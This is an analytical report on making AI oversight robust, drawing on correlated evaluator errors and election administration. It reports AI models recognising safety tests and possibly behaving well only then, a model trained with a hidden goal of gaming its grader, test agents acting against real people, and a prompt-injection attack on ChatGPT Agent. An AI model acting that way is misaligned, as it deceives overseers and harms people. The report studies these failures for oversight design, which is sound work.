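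The courts are also less likely to help than they were with the voter rolls. The Justice Department lost those cases against the states largely because Congress had never given it the power it claimed. But Congress has given the executive broad power over exports, and the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts decisions made under it from most of the usual law on judicial review of government agencies. A company can still argue that an order violates the Constitution or goes beyond the Act.

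Adding evaluators would not have changed who could withdraw the models. Even if METR, Apollo Research and the British institute had all judged them safe, Anthropic would still have had to obey the order. But evaluators with access to a withdrawn model could check whether it was as dangerous as the government said, much as Nevada's officials checked the list of supposed noncitizens. These evaluators would need to be outside the government's control. The American testing centre would be a poor choice because it is part of the Commerce Department, which issued the order.

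The government can also press a company to remove safeguards. According to Asterisk's *AI policy must fail gracefully*, the Department of Defense retaliated against Anthropic for refusing to drop its limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, including by trying to designate the company a supply-chain risk. A company under that pressure might give up a safeguard even if every evaluator had recommended it.

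### Laws that work under a hostile government

The Asterisk essay argues that AI law should not depend on the goodwill of one executive. American policy under both Joe Biden and Donald Trump has assumed that the executive branch would supply the expertise and enforcement. But one president can quickly undo another's work, as Trump did when he rescinded Biden's executive order on AI in the first week of his second term. The essay recommends laws that still work, if less well, when the government in power is hostile or does nothing.

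The proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act, for example, would cover reports of specific and substantial dangers to the public even if nobody had broken a law. Existing law might not protect an engineer who loses their job after reporting that a model displayed a dangerous ability during testing, because most whistleblower laws cover only reports of illegal conduct, and few laws restrict an AI model's abilities.

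The engineer would first complain to the Department of Labor. If the department had made no final decision after 180 days, the engineer could take the case to federal court. A hostile department could therefore delay a case by doing nothing, but could not block it that way. According to the essay, however, the department could still issue a rushed or badly reasoned decision before the deadline.

The essay also proposes giving Congress its own technical experts, as it had from 1972 to 1995 in the Office of Technology Assessment. This would add an evaluator that the president does not run. State attorneys general would also get technical help so that they could judge AI products for themselves. They can already take companies to court, so this would strengthen existing deciders.

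The essay proposes basing this help for the states at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), with legal protection for its independence. That protection would have to be strong, because Trump dismissed the FTC's two Democratic commissioners in March 2025 even though the law allowed a president to remove them only for misconduct or neglect. Placing the experts in several state universities, with funding that Congress had committed years in advance, might make them harder for one president to control.

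Asterisk acknowledges that spreading authority can also slow down a future government with good policies, and that some states will make bad policies. It still favours decentralised power while the risks of AI remain uncertain. However, none of its proposals would let anyone overturn an order like the one in June, so they offer more protection against a government that neglects oversight than against one that abuses it.

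### The case for a single authority on national security

Defenders of executive control can reply that some decisions about AI need one authority. Suppose an intelligence agency learns that a foreign state is preparing to use a newly released model to attack power stations. The evidence may come from a spy whose life would be in danger if the agency shared it with 50 state governments. The attack could begin before several bodies had agreed on what to do.

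If one body orders a halt to a model's release and another can immediately cancel the order, the model may spread while they argue. Once people have downloaded a model, nobody can reliably recall the copies. This is a strong reason to let one authority stop a release immediately and to require everyone to comply while others review the decision.

Urgency is a much weaker reason to let an authority keep a model off the market for months without review than to let it block the model at first. American law already separates these two steps for wiretaps. Under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, the attorney general can approve emergency surveillance immediately but has to apply to a special court within seven days. The judges see secret evidence without making it public.

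A similar rule for AI would have brought the June order before a judge during the 19 days that Anthropic's models were off the market. The review might not be very demanding, because judges tend to defer to the government on national security, and the surveillance court has approved the great majority of applications. But that court can appoint outside experts to advise it. A court reviewing an AI order could ask two or three evaluators with security clearance to test the model separately, and the government would then have to explain any danger it had claimed that none of them could find.

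## When many evaluators miss the same danger

A court would learn little from three evaluators' agreement about a model if they had all used the same flawed test. Evaluators who are honest, skilled and free from pressure can still all pass a dangerous model. The earlier calculation for five bodies left out this risk because it treated their mistakes as independent.

The best-known argument for trusting many judges over one, the jury theorem published in 1785 by the French mathematician the Marquis de Condorcet, rests on the same assumption. Suppose an odd number of jurors decide a yes-or-no question by majority, and each has the same better-than-even chance of being right. If their errors are independent, the majority's chance of being right rises towards certainty as the jury grows. When each juror is right 80 per cent of the time, a majority of five is wrong 5.8 per cent of the time and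 a majority of eleven 1.2 per cent. If each is right less than half the time, a larger jury is more likely to be wrong.

Jurors can violate the independence condition without speaking to one another. If they all believe the same mistaken expert witness, they will be wrong in the same trials.

### What a shared cause does to the arithmetic

In a common-cause failure, a single cause makes several supposedly independent parts fail together. Norman (2004), in *With safety and security, more can be less*, gives the example of a DC-10 airliner. It had three hydraulic lines so that it could survive losing one, but an accident destroyed the part of the fuselage that held all three.

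Suppose that each of five evaluators still misses a danger 20 per cent of the time, but that 5 of those 20 percentage points come from a shared cause, such as a faulty benchmark they all use. When the benchmark fails, all five miss the danger. In the other 95 per cent of cases, each misses it independently with probability q, where 0.05 + 0.95q = 0.20, so q is about 0.158. The chance that all five miss the danger is then

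0.05 + 0.95 × 0.158<sup>5</sup> = 0.0501, or about 5 per cent.

With fully independent errors, the chance of a joint miss was 0.03 per cent. Correlated errors make a joint miss more than 150 times as likely, even though no individual evaluator is any worse.

| Evaluators, each with a veto | All miss, independent errors | All miss, with the shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 4% | 7.4% |
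| 3 | 0.8% | 5.4% |
| 5 | 0.03% | 5.0% |
| 10 | 0.00001% | 5.0% |

The second evaluator helps a great deal and the third somewhat, but the rest add almost nothing. Halving the benchmark's failure rate would cut the chance of a joint miss to 2.5 per cent, which no number of extra evaluators could do.

Shared errors do less damage under other combination rules. Under majority rule, the chance of releasing a dangerous model rises from 5.8 to 7.9 per cent. If the company needs only one approval, the chance falls from 67 to 60 per cent, because evaluators who err together give the company fewer separate chances of finding one that errs. Shared errors therefore do the most damage when every evaluator has a veto, which is also when extra evaluators would otherwise help most.

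### Separate programmers, same mistakes

Nobody seems to have measured how often AI evaluators' errors coincide. The closest evidence comes from software engineers, who once hoped to build very reliable programs by having several teams write versions of the same program and using the majority output. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written versions fail independently.

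In one experiment, 27 students at two American universities each wrote a program that read simulated radar data and decided whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming missile. The researchers told the students not to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests, and the researchers then ran all 27 on a million more.

Of the 27 programs, 23 were right more than 99.9 per cent of the time, including six that never failed. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) calculates that independent errors would have produced about 127 such cases. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once.

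The overlap extended across both universities, so shared teachers do not explain it. Four students assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was equivalent to comparing the angles, which is false once a computer has rounded the numbers. Others forgot one of the possible arrangements when checking whether three points lay on a straight line. The student with the most experience in this kind of programming made several of the same mistakes as the others.

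Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone, and that ordinary testing removes the unusual mistakes and leaves the common ones. If testing does the same for AI, the dangers that survive a developer's own tests will tend to be ones that outside evaluators also find hard to see.

Supporters of the voting method criticized the experiment, and Knight and Leveson accused them of misdescribing it in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. Knight and Leveson had themselves cautioned that one small program could not settle the matter. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment forty years later with AI systems as the programmers.

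Of the 69 combinations of 23 models and three programming languages, 48 produced a program that passed the first 200 tests. In a million further tests, 429 inputs caused at least two programs to fail, compared with the 115 expected if failures were independent. Much of the overlap came from one geometric mistake. To check whether three points fitted inside a circle of a given size, many programs measured the circle that runs through all three points, although a smaller circle can sometimes contain them.

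Using coding tools from different companies helped only a little. Among pairs of programs that had each failed at least once, 65 per cent of pairs written with the same tool failed on exactly the same inputs, compared with 55 per cent of pairs written with different tools.

Majority voting among three programs still reduced the average number of failures per million from 387 to 131. If the programs had kept their individual failure rates but erred independently, it would have fallen to about 0.3. The vote removed mistakes that only one of the three programs made, but it could not remove a mistake that two of them shared.

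### When a backup adds a danger

An extra safeguard can also add a new way for the whole system to fail. This is the first argument in Scott Sagan's *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, which warned against simply adding guards at nuclear plants. Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)* quotes its example of aircraft engines. A spare engine can keep a plane flying when another stops, but any engine can also catch fire and bring the plane down. Sagan assumes that 40 per cent of engine failures are catastrophic in this way.

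Suppose each engine has a 10 per cent chance of failing, an unrealistically high figure that keeps the arithmetic simple. A plane with one engine crashes 10 per cent of the time. With two engines the figure falls to 8.2 per cent, but it rises to 11.5 per cent with three and 15.1 per cent with four. According to Sagan, Boeing used this kind of analysis when it gave the 777 two engines.

AI evaluators can cause accidents too. In one hacking test run by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), agents acted against real people. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that the institute had given the agents internet access because a real attacker would have it. AISI then paused its riskiest hacking tests until it had tightened its controls. OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed similar incidents in July. The circumstances differed, as AISI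 points out, but all three organisations failed to contain the agents they were testing, even though they had separate staff and budgets. Ten more evaluators running such tests with equally weak controls would cause more incidents.

Sagan also argued that people take more risks when they know they have a backup. One example was the space shuttle Challenger, whose booster rockets had two rubber seals in a critical joint. The night before the launch, engineers worried that the cold would stop the first seal from working. Managers at the company that made the boosters dropped their objections after an official reminded them of the second seal, but the cold had weakened both. The sociologist Diane Vaughan instead attributes the decision to launch to NASA's rules, which required data the engineers did not have.

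In Ghaffarzadegan's simulation of extra guards, this kind of overconfidence did not make security worse by itself, but it left the system more exposed to a common-cause failure. A developer might make the shuttle managers' error by dismissing one evaluator's worrying result because four others had passed the model, when all four had used a test that could not detect the problem.

Neglect is harder to prove. More than 100 people reviewed NASA's Genesis spacecraft, which crashed in 2004, apparently because engineers had installed switches upside down. Norman suspects that having so many reviewers made them careless, much as agencies in Ting's model leave work to each other. But careful reviewers would also have missed the error if they had shared a blind spot.

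The size of the effect is largely guesswork. In Sagan's model of neglect, a lone guard is 75 per cent effective and each extra guard takes 15 percentage points off everyone's effectiveness, so a force of six is useless. Bunn instead assumed that each extra guard reduces everyone's effectiveness by 15 per cent of its current level. Six guards are then each still about 33 per cent effective, and their combined protection never collapses. Bunn found no public data showing which assumption was closer to the truth.

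### What AI evaluators have in common

Evaluators often share their tests and software. AISI has published parts of its testing software, and in May 2026 it agreed to work with its Australian counterpart on testing methods and share findings. Sharing can help a new institute produce decent tests much sooner. But a bug in shared software could lead all the countries using it to wrongly conclude that a model is safe.

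Everyone who tests an unreleased model gets it from the developer. If the developer provides a version without the web search and programming tools that customers will have, all the evaluators may underestimate what the model can do, however much their methods differ. They may also rely on the same company documents to decide which dangers to look for.

Evaluators also recruit from a small community. AISI's staff include senior people who used to work at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Their experience is valuable because they know how developers build these models, but they may have brought their former employers' assumptions about which risks are realistic.

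Finally, many evaluators use AI models as judges, because a large test can produce more answers than people have time to read. If five evaluators use the same judge, that part of their work is not independent. Using five different judges would help if those judges made different mistakes.

### AI models that make the same errors

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often AI models make the same mistakes. One dataset, from Stanford's Helm leaderboard, contained 71 models' answers to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions with four options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with 33 per cent if they had chosen among the three wrong options at random. Among 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard, where most questions had ten options, the figure was 42 per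 cent, compared with 13 per cent by chance.

Models from the same company tended to share more errors. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. A judge that shares a model's mistake will mark the wrong answer as right. Kim and colleagues found that this led AI judges to overrate models less accurate than themselves.

They also simulated 20 employers who each used a randomly chosen model to rank applicants for the same job and interviewed the top quarter. About 20 per cent of the applicants got no interviews. If each employer had ranked applicants independently and at random, only 0.3 per cent (0.75<sup>20</sup>) would have been rejected by all 20. Some of the rejected applicants may have been unsuitable, so the gap may not all be error. Still, applicants had far fewer than 20 independent chances of getting an interview.

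Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a measure of how similar two models' mistakes are. Two accurate models agree often simply because both are usually right, so the measure subtracts the agreement that independent models would reach:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

For example, suppose two models each get 90 per cent of a set of yes-or-no questions right. If their errors were independent, both would be right on 81 per cent and both wrong on 1 per cent, so they would agree on 82 per cent. If they actually agree on 91 per cent, κ is (0.91 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or 0.5. Independent models score 0 and identical ones score 1. For questions with more options, the full measure also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and accounts for how confident each model was.

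Goel and colleagues then had nine AI judges mark written answers from 39 models without an answer key. Every judge gave higher marks to models that resembled it, with an average correlation of 0.84 between similarity and marks. Some of the higher marks were deserved, since accurate models resemble accurate judges. After an adjustment for accuracy, the correlation still ranged from 0.35 to 0.65 across judges.

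One judge model from the Qwen family marked a small Qwen model's answers correct 71 per cent of the time and a larger Meta model's 67 per cent. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, which had an answer key, the Meta model scored higher, 51 per cent to 41. An evaluator that relied on this judge would have ranked the two models in the wrong order.

Goel and colleagues found that, among 130 models, the more capable ones made more similar mistakes, even though they compared only models from different developers. They warned that panels of AI judges could lose their independence as models improve. Both papers tested models that are now well out of date, and used general knowledge and reasoning questions instead of safety tests. But the programs Ron and colleagues tested in 2026 came from much newer models and still had many of their faults in common.

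### Models that recognise a test

A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test could mislead all its evaluators at once, even if they had nothing else in common. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96 per cent of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model acts as its developer intends. AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) reports a similar admission by OpenAI about its own models, so the problem is not confined to one company.

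The 96 per cent figure measures how often the model suspected it was being tested, not how often it behaved differently as a result. Evaluators who see only the test cannot easily tell whether suspicion changed a model's behaviour, so five good results may be no more informative than one.

More realistic tests may help for a while, but a different kind of evidence should help more, such as records of what a model did during training or in ordinary work inside the company. An evaluator who reads those records does not need to fool the model. If five evaluators are already running tests, a sixth would probably find more by reading such records than by running another test.

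Even this evidence may become harder to interpret. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports that many of the properties that let overseers catch a misbehaving agent are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

### Differences that catch what others miss

Access determined the outcome of an experiment Anthropic described in March 2025. Its researchers trained a model with the hidden goal of getting high scores from the automated system that graded its answers, even where the grading was odd. For instance, the model had learned that the system gave higher scores to recipes with chocolate, so it added chocolate to dishes where it did not belong. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing about the goal.

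Three of the teams could study the model's inner workings and its training data, and all three found the goal. The fourth could only send the model questions, as a customer would, and did not find it. Four teams are too few to show how often evaluators with such limited access would miss a goal like this. But if all four teams had been limited in the same way, they might well have agreed that nothing was wrong.

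A difference in method helped the American testing centre later that year, when it examined ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user. Its testers found two security flaws that seemed harmless at first because other protections blocked them. They got past those protections by combining the flaws with a trick that made the AI follow an attacker's instructions, and the attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. The testers might have missed the trick if they had known only ordinary software security, or the flaws if they had known only AI.

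The best evidence on differences in funding still comes from outside AI. The auditors in Gujarat reported more truthfully at plants that had not hired them, and credit ratings varied with who paid for them. Five evaluators that all depend on the developer's money have the same reason to be lenient, even if their tests have nothing in common.

A government could not find out whether its evaluators really differed just by waiting for their mistakes to come to light. Butler and Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot establish independence where failures have to be extremely rare. Even in the five-evaluator example, where all five miss the same 5 per cent of dangers, it would take 59 dangerous models to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one that all five missed.

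Bunn faced the same difficulty with terrorist attacks on nuclear plants, and recommended learning from exercises in which mock attackers try to break in. An AI equivalent would be to plant known dangers in several models, as Anthropic did with its hidden goal, and record which evaluators find each one. Planted dangers may be easier to find than natural ones. But if two evaluators kept missing the same planted dangers, the government could give one of them deeper access, or spend the money on a team that works differently.

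## Whether central or local management runs elections more reliably

Planting known dangers is one way to find out what evaluators miss. Another is to put evaluators under a single office that can check their work and tell them how to do it. Reformers have long wanted such an office for elections, especially in the United States, whose system the political scientist Robert Pastor called "decentralized to the point of being dysfunctional". Defenders of local control answer that local officials know their area and can adapt to it.

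Supporters of central and local election management both had little evidence. In *The Effects of Centralising Electoral Management Board Design*, the political scientist Toby James found no published research on what happens when a country centralises elections that local offices already run, so he studied two British referendums in which this had just happened.

### Orders from the centre in Britain

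British local authorities appoint the officials who run elections, and those officials answer to the courts. At the 2010 general election, queues at some polling stations were so long that people could not vote, and some officials had printed too few ballot papers. The Electoral Commission, which oversees elections nationally, normally cannot give local officials orders. It can in referendums, and first did so in 2011, when Wales voted in March on the powers of its assembly and the whole UK voted in May on how to elect MPs.

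The Commission set a minimum number of staff and a maximum of 2,500 voters for each polling station. It told officials to print a ballot paper for every registered voter and to check the identity details on every returned postal vote, although the law required checks on only a fifth of them. Before the May vote, it also sent officials five checklists to complete. Officials who could not comply had to ask for an exemption, and the Commission granted six of the 19 requests. The Commission centralised only the instructions and the checking, while local offices still hired the staff, ran the polling stations and counted the votes.

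James interviewed 74 local officials in 41 organisations across England, Scotland and Wales, as well as four people with a national role, including past and present Commission officials. The interviews were loosely structured so that people could raise the issues they thought important. James then counted how often each effect came up.

The main benefit was that the Commission could see problems before polling day. It initially rated 47 of the 400 local officers running the May referendum as high risk, and visited all of them. By 31 March the number had fallen to 18, and by 6 April to three. Two of those three had inexperienced teams, and the Commission disagreed with the third about how to check and count the ballots.

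Before the Welsh referendum, one office mistakenly used the register for parliamentary elections, which leaves out some people who can vote in local ones. As a result, it failed to send about 900 poll cards telling voters when and where to vote. The Commission discovered this the next day, and the office corrected it within 48 hours. Neighbouring offices were busy with their own registers, and a Commission official told James that it was hard to see how anyone would otherwise have noticed the mistake.

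Local officials talked far more about the costs.

| Effect of the Commission's orders | Mentions in the interviews |
|---|---|
| More consistent service | 8 |
| Errors found or prevented | 3 |
| New ideas and practices | 4 |
| Easier work, for example for new staff | 10 |
| Extra spending | 43 |
| Staff time | 27 |
| Local knowledge overlooked | 42 |
| Lower morale, or worse relations with the Commission | 32 |

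One authority spent about an extra £40,000. Offices printed ballot papers for everyone, although most people had expected a low turnout and only 41 per cent voted. The Commission also wanted officials to watch the printing of poll cards and postal voting packs, so an authority north of Glasgow paid for an employee to make a 500-mile round trip to a printer in Yorkshire and stay away for two nights.

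The limit of 2,500 voters forced some offices to divide one room into two polling stations, which confused voters who had to use the ballot box on the far side of a barrier. The Commission also set the time of the referendum count. One official, who was running local elections on the same day, had to leave 11 counting stations idle and could not finish declaring the results until five in the morning, when staff were tired and more likely to make mistakes.

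These counts do not measure the size of each effect. If the Commission caught an error in one office, few people elsewhere would know about it, so few of the 74 local officials could have mentioned it. Officials who resented taking orders may also have exaggerated the drawbacks, as James acknowledges. One official said that even the longest checklist took about 20 minutes.

The evidence for the benefits has weaknesses too. Every office received the orders at the same time, so there was no control group to show how many of the 47 high-risk offices would have been ready anyway. Offices usually become better prepared as a vote approaches. The Commission also produced the ratings itself, using information the offices submitted, so the fall from 47 to three may partly reflect better paperwork.

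Some of the resentment may have come from how the Commission introduced the orders. Parliament passed the legislation late, so many officials received the orders with little time to prepare. The Commission had the same powers in the 2016 referendum on leaving the European Union. James and Clark's *Delivering Electoral Integrity Under Pressure* reports a survey of 254 local officers from that referendum, about two-thirds of the total. This time, 82 per cent agreed that the management structure had worked well, but officials did not consider it an improvement on the usual system for elections. Neither study compared how many mistakes offices made with and without central orders.

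### Why comparisons between countries say little about centralisation

*Electoral management and the organisational determinants of electoral integrity* (James, Garnett and colleagues) combines two surveys from 2016 and 2017 that covered 78 election management bodies in 72 countries. A senior official at each body described its structure, budget and duties, and 2,029 employees in 52 countries answered questions about their work. The paper identifies seven ways in which these bodies differ, including centralisation, independence from government, capacity, technology and staff.

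In 26 of the 72 countries, local or regional bodies answered to the national one, and in nine they were completely autonomous. Many of the rest had some other arrangement. In Belgium and Switzerland, for example, a national department organises national elections while the regions manage local ones. Croatia creates local commissions for a particular election that report to the central commission. A researcher comparing central with local management would have to leave out about half the countries or force them into one of the two groups.

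The numbers are smaller still within Europe, where James, Garnett and colleagues (2020), in *Building Better Elections*, received answers to this question from 24 countries, only three of which had autonomous local bodies. Those three will also differ from the others in wealth, history and party politics, so no statistical method could isolate the effect of centralisation. The report makes eight recommendations, including more independence, money and training, but none is to centralise or decentralise.

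Datta addresses the question directly in *Are centralized election management bodies suitable for federal structures*, but relies on one case, the 2006 elections in the Indonesian province of Aceh after its civil war. According to James and colleagues, evidence on how most features of an election body affect its performance is scarce or completely lacking.

### Independence in law and in practice

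Researchers know more about independence from government. From the 1990s, international advisers encouraged new democracies to set up independent electoral commissions to stop governments from interfering with the vote. According to *Building Better Electoral Management*, regional studies found that independent bodies improved elections in Latin America and Africa, but global comparisons found a very weak or even negative relationship between independence and election quality.

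In 2015 the political scientists Carolien van Ham and Staffan Lindberg tried to explain the conflict. They grouped countries by whether elections were run by a legally independent body, the government, or a mixture of the two. They measured the quality of elections using ratings by experts on each country, who scored how free and fair each national election had been from 0 to 4. They found that the effect of legal independence depended on how democratic and well governed a country was. Among free countries, elections under independent bodies were not significantly better than those run by governments, after allowing for other differences.

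Countries with bad elections may also be more likely to create independent commissions, perhaps to satisfy foreign donors. Van Ham and Lindberg counted 20 countries that changed the legal form of their election body between 2006 and 2014. Sixteen of them moved towards independence, including Egypt, Syria and Cuba as well as New Zealand. Such changes would make independent bodies look worse in a global comparison even if independence did no harm.

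What an election body can do in practice seems to matter more than its legal design. James, Loeber and colleagues report in *Who runs elections and how can they be improved* that elections are significantly better where election bodies can operate independently of the government. But this independence is only weakly connected to legal design. Ministries run national elections in Denmark and Finland, which experts rate among the best in the world, while Russia has a separate Central Election Commission. A government that wants to control a legally independent commission can appoint loyal members or cut its budget. Ministry officials can sometimes refuse an improper order if the courts, the press and their own profession will support them.

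International IDEA's *Independence in Electoral Management* warns that legal independence is not enough to prevent political interference. However, some of the statistical evidence may overstate the value of practical independence, because the same experts rate both the election body's independence and the quality of the election. An expert who believes that a government rigged an election will probably also say that it controlled the election body, so the two ratings will tend to agree for that reason alone.

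Capacity also matters, but is hard to measure. The electoral bodies' budgets collected by James and colleagues ranged from less than one cent per person in Afghanistan and Mozambique to $39 in Zimbabwe, where observers have often criticised elections. The bodies also have different duties, so their budgets are not directly comparable. James and colleagues found that countries ran elections better when staff had good working conditions, less stress and a say in decisions. If that relationship is causal, the low morale in Britain in 2011 could eventually have harmed its elections.

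*Are polarised elections the hardest to deliver* examined four possible influences on how well countries manage elections, but centralisation was not one of them. A culture of corruption, the election body's autonomy, its capacity, and political polarisation among voters all helped to predict the quality of management after the researchers allowed for other differences between countries.

### Lost votes in the United States

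American data allow a different comparison, between local offices that run the same presidential election on the same day. The usual measure is the residual vote rate, the share of voters whose ballots contain no valid recorded vote for the top office:

Residual vote rate = (voters who turned out − votes counted for president) / voters who turned out.

If 10,000 people turn out and officials count 9,890 votes for president, the rate is 1.1 per cent. The other 110 voters may have marked two candidates, used a machine that failed to record their choice, or deliberately left the question blank.

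The measure became prominent after the 2000 presidential election, when Florida officials struggled to interpret punch-card ballots that voters had not punched all the way through. About 2 per cent of American voters that year had no recorded vote for president. Congress responded with the Help America Vote Act of 2002, which gave the states more than $3 billion to replace old voting machines and make other improvements. MIT Election Data and Science Lab's *2024 EPI Methodology Report* (2026) puts the average rate for the 2004, 2008 and 2012 presidential elections at 1.05 per cent.

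The rate fell by almost half while local offices still ran elections. Better machines probably explain much of the drop, but officials and voters had also learned from Florida to be more careful. Central funding seems to have helped where many local offices shared a problem and could not easily pay to fix it.

The rate rose to 1.42 per cent in 2016, fell to 0.89 per cent in 2020 and was 1.06 per cent in 2024. The 2016 rise was largely due to voters who did not want any of the candidates. In Nevada, where such voters can mark "none of these candidates" and have it recorded as a vote, the rate fell that year. The MIT lab estimates that between 0.5 and 0.75 per cent of voters deliberately skip the presidential race at each election. If so, mistakes and faulty equipment lost about three to six votes in every thousand in 2024.

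The rate of lost votes differs a great deal between states and between counties. Among the state figures that the lab uses to set its scale, the highest was 3.85 per cent in Illinois in 2000 and the lowest was 0.17 per cent in the District of Columbia in 2012. Most counties have very low rates, and a few have much higher ones. The lab could not calculate a rate for seven states in 2024, including Texas and Pennsylvania, because they do not require local offices to report turnout, so nobody can use this measure, the best-known national one, to check the offices in those states.

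The residual vote rate is one of 19 indicators in the lab's Elections Performance Index, which scores each state between 0 and 1. Others include waiting times, rejected mail ballots and whether the state requires audits after an election. Minnesota came first in 2024, according to the Minnesota Secretary of State's *Minnesota Ranked #1 on MIT’s Elections Performance Index* (2026). Its cities and counties run the polling stations, so a state can evidently score well with local management.

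Most states score fairly close together. New Mexico was seventh in 2024 with 0.865, and Montana was 48th with 0.717. Small changes can therefore move a state a long way in the rankings. Kansas rose from 44th in 2020 to 23rd with a gain of 0.071, while Iowa fell from third to 19th with a loss of 0.060. Missing data caused the largest part of Iowa's fall, because the state had stopped reporting several basic figures, such as how many people voted early.

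*U.S. Election Administration Remained Strong in 2024*, by the MIT Election Data and Science Lab, concludes that American election administration has improved across the board since 2008. This is evidence that thousands of local offices can improve without a national body in charge, although the lab's index covers convenience much more thoroughly than security. The index also includes no nationally run system, so it cannot show whether one would have improved faster.

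The index allows a rough comparison within the United States, because Alaska and Delaware run their elections at the state level. In 2024, voters waited an average of 21 minutes in Alaska and 18 in Delaware, compared with about 10 nationally. But two states are far too few to support a conclusion, and the figures come from a survey of about 200 voters in each. Indiana, where counties run the elections, had the longest average wait, also 21 minutes.

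### Checking evaluators' work from the centre

The most useful lesson for AI is that an outside body can find mistakes without having power over the people who made them. While preparing the 2024 index, the MIT Election Data and Science Lab noticed that several Wisconsin municipalities seemed to have reported too few absentee ballots. It asked the state's election commission, which confirmed the problem and supplied corrected figures. The lab has no power over Wisconsin's clerks, but it found the errors by checking figures from the whole country for inconsistencies and unlikely changes.

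A single office could do something similar for AI evaluators testing the same model. Before starting, each evaluator could report which version it had received, which tools the model could use and which languages the tests would cover. The office might then notice that one evaluator had an out-of-date version, or that all of them lacked a tool customers would have. An evaluator working alone could easily miss either problem, just as the Welsh office did not realise it had the wrong register.

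This kind of checking works best for mistakes that are obvious once someone looks. Anyone who knows the rules can recognise the wrong register, but a report that an AI model behaved well may look the same whether the model is safe or has detected that it was being tested. A central office would need to run its own tests, or pay someone else to, to tell the difference.

Detailed orders are riskier than reporting requirements. The British Commission's mistakes about staffing and counting times affected offices across the country, whatever their local circumstances. Likewise, if a central AI office ordered every evaluator to use the same test, any flaw in that test would affect all their evaluations. The British study somewhat supports central checking, but it gives less support to telling experienced people exactly how to do their work.

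None of this research shows that either one national body or many local ones would evaluate AI more reliably. It gives better reasons to look at practical independence and capacity, which either arrangement can lack. The American testing centre is a single national body, but it has too little independence and capacity.

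## Attacks, leaks and harassment

An oversight body that lacks money and skilled staff is easier to break into and more likely to make mistakes. Adding more bodies gives attackers more places to get in. Whether that helps an attacker depends on what they want.

### Changing a verdict or stealing a secret

Suppose that five bodies decide by majority whether a company may release a model, and that an attacker has a 5 per cent chance of breaking into each of them. To change the decision, the attacker has to control at least three of the five, for example by altering their test results. If the break-ins are independent, the chance of that is

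10 × 0.05<sup>3</sup> × 0.95<sup>2</sup> + 5 × 0.05<sup>4</sup> × 0.95 + 0.05<sup>5</sup> = 0.0012, or about 0.1 per cent.

A spy who wants to copy the model has an easier job. If all five bodies hold a copy, the spy needs to get into only one, and the chance of getting into at least one is 1 − 0.95<sup>5</sup>, or 23 per cent.

| Number of bodies | Attacker controls a majority | Attacker steals a shared secret |
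|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 3 | 0.7% | 14% |
| 5 | 0.1% | 23% |
| 9 | 0.003% | 37% |

The 5 per cent is only an illustration, and small bodies may well be weaker than a large one. But each of the five would need a 19 per cent chance of a break-in before a majority was as easy to corrupt as a single regulator with a 5 per cent chance. Secrets are much harder to protect. To keep the overall chance of a leak at 5 per cent, each of the five would have to cut its own chance to about 1 per cent.

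The difficulty of an attack also depends on how the bodies' decisions are combined. If every body has a veto, an attacker must corrupt all five to get a dangerous model approved but only one to block a safe model, just as an attacker needs to breach only one to steal a secret they all hold.

These figures also assume that the break-ins are independent of each other. A further 1 per cent chance that an attacker gets into software all five bodies use would raise the chance of corrupting a majority from 0.1 to 1.1 per cent. The chance of a leak would hardly change, because it was already high.

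### The Russian intrusions of 2016

American election offices faced both kinds of attack before the 2016 presidential election, when Russia probed their computers. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Russian Active Measures Campaigns and Interference in the 2016 U.S. Election* (2019) draws on hearings, interviews and intelligence reports from the following years.

From about June to September 2016, Russian hackers scanned election websites for weaknesses. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) first counted 21 states as targets, but later concluded that the hackers had probably scanned all 50. Having many separate systems gave little protection at this stage, since a computer can scan 50 states' websites almost as easily as one.

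The hackers got into Illinois's voter registration database on 23 June by sending it commands through the online registration page, a technique called SQL injection. The Senate Intelligence Committee records that staff noticed nothing for almost three weeks because the hackers took little data at first. On 12 July staff saw a surge in traffic, and the next day they took the website and database offline. The hackers kept trying to connect five times a second until 12 August.

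The hackers had viewed up to 200,000 voter records in a database covering 14 million voters. The records included addresses, dates of birth and partial Social Security numbers. The hackers could have changed or deleted data, but the committee knew of no evidence that they had.

Russian military intelligence also broke into election systems in a second state, which the committee does not name. Each county there chose, configured and ran its own systems. In December 2017 the state's senior election officials told the committee that there was "never an attack on our systems". The FBI had opened an investigation more than a year earlier. By June 2018, none of the four counties it was concerned about had accepted DHS's offers of help.

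The committee found no evidence that anyone had changed votes or altered voter records, and the systems that the hackers entered in the two states did not count votes. The lack of evidence is only modestly reassuring because, as the committee acknowledged, its view was limited. DHS relied almost entirely on states to report scanning, so if a state searched its logs badly, DHS might never learn of an attack. In a dissent, Senator Ron Wyden also pointed out that DHS had not carried out a forensic examination of any voting machines.

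### Warnings that nobody acted on

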